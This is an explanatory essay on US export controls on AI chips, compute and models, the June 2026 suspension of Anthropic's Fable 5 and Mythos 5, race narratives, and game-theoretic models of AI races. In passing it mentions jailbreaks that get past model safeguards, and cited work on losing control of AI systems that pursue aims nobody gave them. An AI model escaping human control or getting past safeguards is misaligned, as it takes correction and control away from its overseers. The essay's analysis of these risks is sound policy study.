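# Fear of a Rival's AI Progress as a Reason to Restrict Access, and the Effects of Emergency Framing

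## What is restricted, from whom and for what reason

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and their American maker, Anthropic, complied by switching both off for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The Department of Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

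The June order was an access restriction, meaning a rule or company decision that keeps some people or states from obtaining AI chips, computing power or a model, or from using a model. Companies restrict access by choosing their customers. Anthropic, for example, had at first released Mythos only to a group of partners. Governments mostly use export controls, laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to a foreign country or person. Since October 2022 the United States has repeatedly tightened its controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, mainly against China. Defenders of the controls often argue that America leads in AI and that China will close the gap if it can buy what it needs.

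### From the chip factory to the user

An AI model reaches its user through a long supply chain, and a government or company can restrict access at several points along it. Restrictions work much better at some of these points than at others.

The supply chain begins with the machines that make chips, which no single government controls. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023) reports that when the United States added chip-making equipment to its rules in October 2023, it was apparently trying to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had recently introduced. These machines are harder to smuggle than chips because of their size, so a restricted buyer is more likely to get them from a supplier in a country that restricts fewer of them. This problem is called foreign availability, the degree to which the target can get an equivalent elsewhere or make it. The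 Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* warns that it can make a control ineffective.

Chips are harder to control. Washington can restrict sales of many leading chips because American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design them, but a chip is small and easy to resell. As US rules on sales to China tightened in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China. Chinese companies could also design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Department of Commerce, enforces the rules with limited resources. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the policy consultant Jimmy Goodrich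 compared its task to finding a needle in a haystack, since nobody had a baseline of where the chips and data centres were.

A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. Remote access to processing power, which the industry calls "compute", means using chips in someone else's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology, as WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The owner of the data centre decides who can use them. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND pointed out in the ChinaTalk discussion that, unlike missiles, AI chips can be used without having them at home. Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and other American cloud companies.

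Renting of this kind was not clearly illegal. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It changed its position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute, which National Law Review calculates as about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips already installed abroad can need new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so by its terms Chinese companies can still rent there. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the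 legal authority for every part of the rule, since a bill to extend that authority has not become law.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to guard. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's help. A developer controls its weights only while they stay secret, and a single theft can end that control because the file can be copied perfectly and the copies can't be recalled. Many developers don't keep their weights secret and instead release open-weight models, which anyone may download.

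Most users have no access to a model's weights. They send requests to a company's servers and get answers back. The company can refuse a request, close an account or, as happened in June, withdraw a model worldwide, so its service is the easiest place to cut off access quickly. Users can still get around these controls by lying about who they are or by finding a "jailbreak", a way past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak. A competitor with an ordinary account can also collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

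BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of US export regulations, excludes published information and software, along with the results of fundamental research. Authors and their employers can still decline to publish, but secrecy has a poor record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord examines how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, and concludes that key ideas in AI would leak even under security of that standard.

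### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority to control "dual-use" exports, which have both civilian and military uses, for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls and consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

A dealer in Taiwan who wants to send a server full of American AI chips to a data centre in Norway must first find out whether the US regulations cover the server. They cover everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and many foreign-made items. Coverage alone does not oblige the dealer to do anything.

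The next step is the Commerce Control List, which assigns code numbers to goods, software and technology, including advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The code and the destination determine whether the dealer needs a licence. He needs one for China but not for Norway. Since November 2026, he has generally needed one for Malaysia too, unless the recipient has an American parent company. BIS judges each licence application under a stated policy. This may be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban.

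The dealer still has to check the end-use rules, which depend on what the buyer will do with the item. If he knows that the Norwegian data centre will rent enough compute to a Chinese company, he needs a licence after all. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and under the November rule BIS presumes it if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers. BIS took a similar approach in May 2025, when it announced that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

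BIS can also restrict exports without using the list, by writing privately to a company to "inform" it that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) discusses the June order as a use of this power, though the government has never published the order or its legal basis. Such letters usually concern sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers. Just Security called it unprecedented for an order to cover every foreign national in the world.

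The regulations reach foreign-made goods in two ways:

- **American content.** A foreign product falls under US rules if controlled American parts or software make up more than a certain share of its value. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few under the heaviest sanctions. For some goods there is no threshold: certain foreign chip-making machines on their way to China come under US rules, subject to some exclusions, if they contain a single American chip of a specified kind.
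- **American technology.** Under what BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* covers, goods that foreigners make with US technology may also need a licence, even with no American part inside.

These provisions let the US government bind a chip factory in Taiwan or an equipment maker in Europe. They also give foreign firms a reason to design products without American parts and know-how.

A person's nationality can matter as much as their location. If a company lets a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States, the law may treat that as a "deemed export". The June order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter that ended it explicitly lifted the licence requirement for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that internal tools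 and automated agents could create the same problem if they pass a foreign colleague's requests to a controlled model.

### Denial and nonproliferation

Any of these measures can be meant to slow one named rival state (denial) or to keep a dangerous capability from anyone who might misuse it, whatever their nationality (nonproliferation). Denial succeeds if the rival falls further behind, even if the capability spreads everywhere else. Nonproliferation requires keeping the capability from terrorists even in friendly countries, and the rival government might be a partner in that effort.

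Officials use the language of both nonproliferation and denial, often at once. In December 2024, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) presented new chip rules as a way to "further impair" China's capability to produce advanced chips, which is denial with a military justification. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the remote-access rule when it came out in November 2026. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he praised it for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands", which could describe nonproliferation, and for protecting "America's lead in the AI race", which describes denial.

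A January 2025 rule on model weights shows that the difference has practical consequences. Its stated goal, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), was to keep advanced models from "malicious actors", which is the language of nonproliferation. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, an amount of computing that Heim put at more than $100 million. It exempted any model whose weights were public.

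The rule made some sense as a way to deny Chinese laboratories the weights of the strongest American models, which were closed. As a nonproliferation measure it was close to backwards, because it controlled weights that a developer kept private but not equally dangerous weights published on the internet, where criminals and hostile states could get them. Heim noted that no public model had yet crossed the threshold, so the gap concerned future models. The rule was hardly tested. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights altogether, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

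According to Anthropic, the government issued the June order because it was worried about a jailbreak. The order restricted access by nationality, even though an American can use a jailbreak as well as a foreigner can.

Some people reject denial and prefer a diffusion strategy, which means selling American chips and models widely so that the rest of the world comes to depend on them. The term can be confusing because the January 2025 "AI Diffusion Rule" restricted diffusion. Governments also mix the two approaches. When BIS (2026) announced its remote-access rule, it promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology".

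### Races and emergencies

Moolenaar's "AI race" is an example of a race narrative, the claim that two states are competing to reach a finish line in AI and that the loser will suffer lasting harm. This claim about the world may be right or wrong. Emergency framing concerns procedure. A speaker presents an issue as so urgent and grave that people should set aside ordinary deliberation and limits. Scholars of international relations use the word "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat that warrants exceptional measures. A speech alone does not achieve this, because an audience has to accept the claim.

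One can want a restriction and still object to treating it as an emergency. In June, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Instead it received a letter at 5:21 p.m. that gave no details of the security concern. The chip rules show a milder form of haste. BIS issued the rules of October 2023, January 2025 and November 2026 as "interim" rules, and the last of these came into force two months before the deadline for public comments. But because BIS did this three times in a row, it looks more like the agency's habit than a response to any particular alarm.

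Race narratives and emergency measures may also reinforce each other through a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe and prompt a response, even if neither wants a conflict. For example, the United States might cut off China's access to chips because it fears Chinese military AI. China might see this as an attempt to hold it back and spend more on its own chips, which the United States might then take as proof that it was right.

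Hatz found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy rather than a specific weapon, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military applications. Missiles have few uses other than threatening or striking an enemy, so one side's missiles are a more or less direct threat to the other. But a model that reads X-rays in Shanghai doesn't harm anyone in Chicago, and a control that keeps chips from a weapons laboratory may also keep them from a hospital. Competition in a general-purpose technology also has no obvious end point. People who expect AI to give its first owner a large enough lead to dominate every rival would dispute that last point, and a good part of the case for denying rivals access depends on whether they are right.

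The dispute over access therefore involves two independent questions. The first is whether a rival's progress, or the fear of it, justifies keeping chips, compute and models from people who want them. The second is whether emergency framing keeps controls in place after the reasons for them have gone, and whether it speeds up the race it warns about.

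## The argument from a rival's progress, premise by premise

The argument for denying a rival access to AI is often a single sentence: China is close behind, so America should stop selling it chips. That conclusion follows from China's progress only if five things are true.

- Nearness and intent: the rival is close to a dangerous level of AI and is trying to reach it.
- Stakes: its success would do grave harm.
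- Effectiveness: the restriction costs the rival more time than the rival wins back by responding to it.
- Use of the time gained: somebody spends that time on something worth having.
- Necessity: no milder measure would do.

A restriction works only if it slows a rival down more than it spurs the rival on. Suppose a chip ban sets Chinese developers back 18 months but also frightens the Chinese government into funding a domestic chip industry. If that industry saves the developers 12 months, the net delay is six months. If it saves them 24, the ban has left them six months ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

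Nearness and stakes can make up for each other, since a small chance of catastrophe may justify as much caution as a large chance of something merely bad. But effectiveness and use of the time are both necessary. However frightening the rival is, a restriction is useless if it gains no time, or if it gains two years and everybody wastes them.

### The case for holding China back

An early official version of this argument came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. They wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in chips, and to get the Netherlands and Japan to help keep the most advanced chip-making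 machines from China. A rival with better AI would have better weapons and better spies, which is an ordinary reason to withhold military technology, so their argument did not depend on AI surpassing human beings.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a more ambitious version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to become militarily superior, then offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues collect statements of this kind in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) and note that the people who make them seldom promise success, because they also regard China as a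 serious contender.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the chip controls mattered more than ever, though many people concluded that they had failed. He estimated that DeepSeek had matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, there would be two AI powers, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise only America and its allies would have such systems, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help to build better AI.

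Amodei also addressed smuggling. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced chips. Some were legal, China had probably bought others before Washington banned them, and smugglers had very likely supplied the rest. He did not think the controls were designed to stop quantities like that. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not $100 billion's worth.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that denying autocracies chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. He didn't think the denial could last longer, because he expected China to eventually make its own chips.

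In the 2025 essay the lead is a route to lasting superiority. In the 2026 essay it also provides time for caution. These uses conflict, because every month of extra testing shortens the lead. A country could do some of each, but Amodei gives no rule for dividing the time. In January 2026 he still called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, though by September he was asking the industry to slow down.

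Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that if AI began to improve itself quickly, a few months might separate human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones, so a lead of that length could be decisive. He therefore worried at least as much about Chinese spies in American laboratories as about chips. Like Amodei, he wanted America to have a lead it could partly "cash in" to make its systems safe. He proposed that once China saw it had lost, Washington would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted rules on safety and nonproliferation.

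Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find several gaps in this plan. China would have to do nothing while America extended its lead, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without inflicting more damage than America could bear. An American monopoly might also help a would-be dictator inside America. And the American government would have to want the safety rules, but in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superhuman AI would do what people intend.

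That last objection also applies to Amodei's buffer. An export control restricts buyers in China but does not slow American companies, so using the time gained for safety requires a separate law or agreement. Amodei recognises this and wants a common legal framework for AI companies in democracies. He complains that American policymakers have largely rejected both parts of his programme.

### Selling instead of withholding

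Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, wants to sell more of them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese chip companies the energy and government support to develop faster. David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser that year, made the diffusion strategy part of American policy.

They argue that a customer who can't buy American chips will buy Huawei's. Huawei would then have money to improve its next chip, and programmers would learn to write for its hardware instead of Nvidia's. If this happened across Asia and the Gulf, China would end up supplying the computers on which most of the world runs AI, and America would lose both the revenue and the influence. Selling, they say, keeps those customers and also keeps China dependent on a foreign supplier that can hold back its best products.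 Sacks defended selling China only chips below the top of the range.

On this view, denying chips is ineffective because the rival's response more than makes up for the delay, and unnecessary because selling second-best chips would protect most of the lead with much smaller drawbacks. Supporters of diffusion also see the stakes mainly in terms of who supplies the world's technology, whereas Amodei is concerned with whether a country could use AI to conquer others.

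Amodei strongly disagrees with this. In January 2026, as Washington moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, he compared the sale to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). His more useful reply is that nobody can make China dependent on American chips, because it has already decided to build its own chip industry and will do so whether or not Nvidia sells there. He thinks sales in the meantime only help China's AI companies.

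If Huawei lacks customers, a ban on Nvidia's chips gives it more. But if it lacks machines and factory space, it can already sell every chip it makes, and each Nvidia chip that reaches China adds to the country's supply. When Amodei wrote about DeepSeek, he thought that Chinese factories were struggling to meet demand at home, and he pointed out that there was no notable cluster of Huawei's AI chips outside China. This supports his case for restricting sales to China. It is a weaker argument for restricting sales to other countries, because China's shortage won't last forever and a Malaysian company that has learned to do without American suppliers may not return to them.

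Diffusion also has a problem. Foreign customers' dependence gives America influence only if America might cut them off, and each cutoff gives other customers a reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic's foreign users got such a reason in June 2026.

Neither side is disinterested. Nvidia makes money from selling chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

### The dangers of running ahead

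Other critics think the race itself is the danger. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against racing on grounds of self-interest alone. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. A country races if its main aim is to develop AGI first, which gives it reason to avoid any rule that slows its own developers and to slow its competitors where it can.

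They mostly dispute how useful the time would be. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or use it in their own work, before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also tests whether a system is dangerous, and the answer is of little use to people who can't stop without losing the race. Some of the dangers also have no technical fix. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly can still help that owner seize power, or frighten a rival into war.

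Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with a table of payoffs in which only the order of the numbers matters. As the racers see it, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does, so it should race whatever the rival does. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still never does worse than holding back, because the payoff is the same if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

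Rendall and colleagues add an argument from international relations. They name three risks of a race:

- being overtaken, since at most one side can win and it may not be America;
- war, because each side may automate military decisions to save time, misjudge how strong the other's AI is, or fear that the balance is tipping for good;
- loss of control, in which AI far more capable than people pursues aims that nobody gave it.

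They consider losing control of AI by far the worst risk, and it was absent from older arms races. It also changes the stakes condition, because defeat by China is no longer the only catastrophe to avoid, and a measure that makes defeat less likely might make others more likely. They also dispute the nearness and intent conditions, since they see no clear sign that China is racing to superhuman AI.

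None of this is a direct argument for selling chips. A country could withhold chips and still develop its own AI slowly, which is roughly what Amodei recommends. But Rendall and colleagues cite the decision to let some H200s go to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced. If scholars see chip controls as racing, Beijing probably does too, whatever Washington intends.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente is against America's security interests, whatever one thinks of China. A writer in the magazine Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and fears what an American military that had just invaded another country would do with the power the entente would give it.

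Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Like the critics of racing, they fear that officials will accept a large risk of losing control of AI because they find falling behind unthinkable. They expect deterrence to prevent this. If one superpower tried to build an AI that could dominate the other, its rival would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks if possible and with missiles as a last resort. Since both would know this, neither would try. They also want governments to track AI chips the way they track nuclear material, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states. China could take part in this kind of nonproliferation, whereas Schmidt's commission had wanted to keep China two generations behind.

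Deterrence is an odd answer to the necessity condition, because threatening to sabotage data centres is hardly milder than refusing to sell chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that companies will protect their systems so well that missiles are the only way left to sabotage them, and that one side will fire them at a data centre it has misidentified. They prefer agreements with inspection and penalties, but admit that few people have proposed strong enough penalties and that without cooperation, racing may look like one of the few options left.

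### If a lead can be decisive, and if it can't

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". Amadori and colleagues describe how believers expect AI to provide one. In this account, AI starts to do the work of AI researchers, and from then on the leader's advantage grows by itself. The leader then uses its AI to invent weapons and defences that make even a nuclear arsenal useless, and can disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. This sequence depends on people staying in control of the AI.

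If all this is right, months matter and the stakes are about as high as they could be. But a state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage also has a motive to attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would risk nuclear war over research that still looks harmless, but they think one might if the other's AI were visibly improving itself. People are also most likely to lose control of AI during rapid self-improvement, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, and if they do, no country has the advantage.

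The argument also depends on timing. Denial that lasts a few years at most can prevent Chinese domination only if the decisive period falls within those years. In January 2026, Amodei thought this was very likely, though he added that he would oppose the sales on a longer timeline too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that there may be no single step that gives its owner dominance, which would make denial harder to defend. If AI came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. China could then gain a decisive advantage only by getting far ahead, and it is nowhere near that while it trails by some months. To prevent it, America would only have to keep up. Controls that widen the gap would bring America closer to a decisive advantage of its own. Some supporters of the entente may want that, but it goes beyond self-defence,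 and China would have good reason to see it as a threat. Amodei could reply that, because of China's industrial base, equality in AI would not mean equality in power.

A large lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leading laboratories cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their model weights, and won't be able to soon. A rival that steals the weights closes much of the gap at once, if it has the skill and the chips to use them. This is an argument for guarding the weights at least as carefully as the chips.

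If no lead is ever decisive, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call the competition a race, since it has no finish line and the loser can catch up. Denying China chips might still be worthwhile. With fewer chips, China might have weaker drones and cyberattacks in a war over Taiwan, and the commission in 2021 considered an advantage of that kind enough to justify denial. Amodei adds that even if several powers had strong AI and none could conquer the others, an autocracy could use it to repress its own people so thoroughly that they could never overthrow it. This is a serious worry, but chip controls are probably a poor remedy, because watching a population doesn't require the world's best AI, and Amodei himself says China already does it.

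If the race has no finish line, governments have less reason to hurry. A government could try a control for two years, measure its effects and drop it if the costs were too high. The case for denying a rival access would then resemble the case for an ordinary arms embargo, whose benefits have to be weighed against lost trade.

### Acting against a distant threat

Denying China access is preventive, because it responds to a danger from AI that China does not yet have. Philosophers of war have long been suspicious of prevention. They usually start with the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that such an act could be excused only by a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

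Michael Walzer relaxed this standard in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He did not think a neighbour's growing strength was enough to justify war.

One reason for the distinction is that a distant threat may never arrive, because the rival may fail or change its mind. Such a threat also leaves time to try something else. The people a preventive war kills have usually done nothing yet to make them fair targets. David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), was also concerned about the general rule, because if fear of a rising rival entitles one state to attack, it entitles the rival as well, and many pairs of states fear each other.

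Refusing to sell a chip is much less serious than bombing a factory. People in China have a right not to be killed but no comparable right to an Nvidia processor, and Washington can reverse its refusal. So refusing to sell should require much less moral justification. But Luban's objection still applies. China can say that America is ahead, that prominent Americans openly want predominance, and that their success might do China grave harm. If this reasoning justifies American controls on chips, it also justifies Chinese controls on whatever America needs from China.

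The best moral argument for acting early is that America can't get the chips back once they are in a Chinese data centre, so a government that waited for an imminent threat would act too late. This fits Walzer's condition that waiting must greatly increase the risk, but his requirement of a clear intent to injure is harder to meet.

Two other principles from the ethics of war also apply. Proportionality requires that the expected good outweigh the harm, including harm to bystanders. Here the good is uncertain. Someone who gives each of the five conditions an 80 percent chance, taking the others as given, should put the chance that all five hold at about one in three. Restricting access could still be proportionate if the danger is terrible and the restriction does little harm.

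The harm, however, begins at once, and much of it falls on people who have no part in the rivalry, such as the owners of a Malaysian data centre waiting for an American licence, or the customers who lost access to Anthropic's two models in June. Amodei says he wants to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine, but the same chips serve both. The entente also poses a problem for third countries, including those that have only declined to choose a side, because it would offer them a share of the benefits in return for political support.

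Necessity requires the least harmful measure that would work, and there are milder measures than a ban. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research with rivals, as America did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research restricts no one's access, and it would help if the danger is an accident, but not if a government uses a perfectly obedient AI to attack its neighbours. To guard against such an attack, America could let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres that it can inspect, and cut them off if they do something alarming. A supporter of denial would answer that by then the companies may have trained the model and copied its weights to China.

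## What game-theoretic models say about races and denial

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. A very small example is enough to show how a race can start. Suppose America and China can each race to build the most powerful AI possible or hold back, and each values the outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
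| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are invented. For both states, the best outcome is that neither races, because racing is expensive and dangerous, and the worst is holding back while the other races.

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average, or 1 + 3p. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one half. If both states hold back, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both race. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, and they call a game with these two equilibria a trust dilemma.

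An export control can matter in this game simply as a signal. If new chip controls lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of American restraint from 60 percent to 40 percent, Beijing should switch from holding back to racing.

Now suppose both governments come to believe that the winner takes all, so that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always one more than holding back. A state should therefore race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Both race, and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 4 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the outcomes ranked as in the table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing.

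The two games differ only in what the two governments believe about the prize, with no change in laboratories' capabilities or anyone's intentions. A race narrative can therefore produce the race it describes, if leaders accept it. Even partial acceptance can make restraint less likely. If leaders value racing alone at 3.5, they need to be more than two-thirds sure of the rival's restraint before they hold back, and at 4 they gain nothing by holding back even if they are certain of it. But the narrative may be true, in which case the correct value is 5 and a leader who kept using 3 would be mistaken. Game theory can identify the belief that matters here, but judging whether it is correct requires evidence about AI.

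### How much safety a lead buys

A developer can also race more or less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this choice that several later models extend. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing disaster.

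A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing to the rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team can see every other team's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, the second team will choose slightly less than 0.5 and win, because it prefers an even chance of success to a defeat worth nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, where the second team could not win even by abandoning every precaution. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

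A larger lead does make the race safer, much as Amodei hopes. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 leaves 40 percent. But if a chip ban doubles the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 and also doubles the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.6. By this formula, denial makes the race safer only if it raises the lead proportionally more than it raises the enmity.

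Armstrong and colleagues also compare races in which the teams know different things. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A high µ means that skill matters a lot relative to cutting corners. Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether taking a risk would help. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks. When every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from pairs of teams that discover they are close in capability. Full knowledge is the most dangerous case when enmity is high, but it is safer than partial knowledge when enmity is moderate and skill matters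 less, as in the bottom row.

More teams usually make things worse. With five teams instead of two, the zero in the top row rises to 60 percent. This favours a control that removes a competitor altogether, but counts against one that frightens several countries into starting their own programmes.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. When a race isn't decisive, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so states have little reason to do it. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Letting rivals know each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, is worse only in very decisive races.

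The United States and China are somewhere between these cases. Anyone can test a released model, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

Emergency framing can also cause harm by convincing officials that progress is certain and that a few months will decide everything. Officials who believe this have a reason to cut corners, whether or not they are right. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that giving in to unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may increase the risk. They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's experiments are dangerous too, both sides take less care, because each receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. The winner would then still have reason to worry about accidents in the losing country.

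### A rival that is behind but still in the race

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let the two states learn as the race goes on, so the one behind may catch up. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. For both states, a disaster is worse than losing.

In one of their illustrations, a state has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster if it uses the most powerful version it can build, and a 1 percent chance if it uses a version one step less advanced. A laggard's best version may be no more capable than the leader's second-best, but the laggard understands it less well. Using that version now therefore carries an 11 percent risk, whereas if the laggard caught up first, it could get the same performance at a 1 percent risk.

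A laggard takes the gamble if it strongly hates losing and its inferior technology is still good enough to win. The race would then be safer if it caught up. If it hates losing only moderately, or its technology is poor, it waits, and the race is safer than it would be if the two were level. A laggard so far behind that even recklessness offers little chance of winning tends to give up, and the danger is then often at its lowest. Hatz's summary of the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors covers only part of its result.

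This complicates the case for denial, because a control that turns an equal into a frustrated laggard may make a disaster more likely, while setting the laggard back until it is hopeless may make one less likely. A company whose models are seven to ten months behind, as Amodei estimated DeepSeek's were, does not seem hopeless. It is harder to say whether Chinese enmity is high enough to prompt the gamble. Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results as a general argument for widening or narrowing gaps, and think that reducing enmity may work better.

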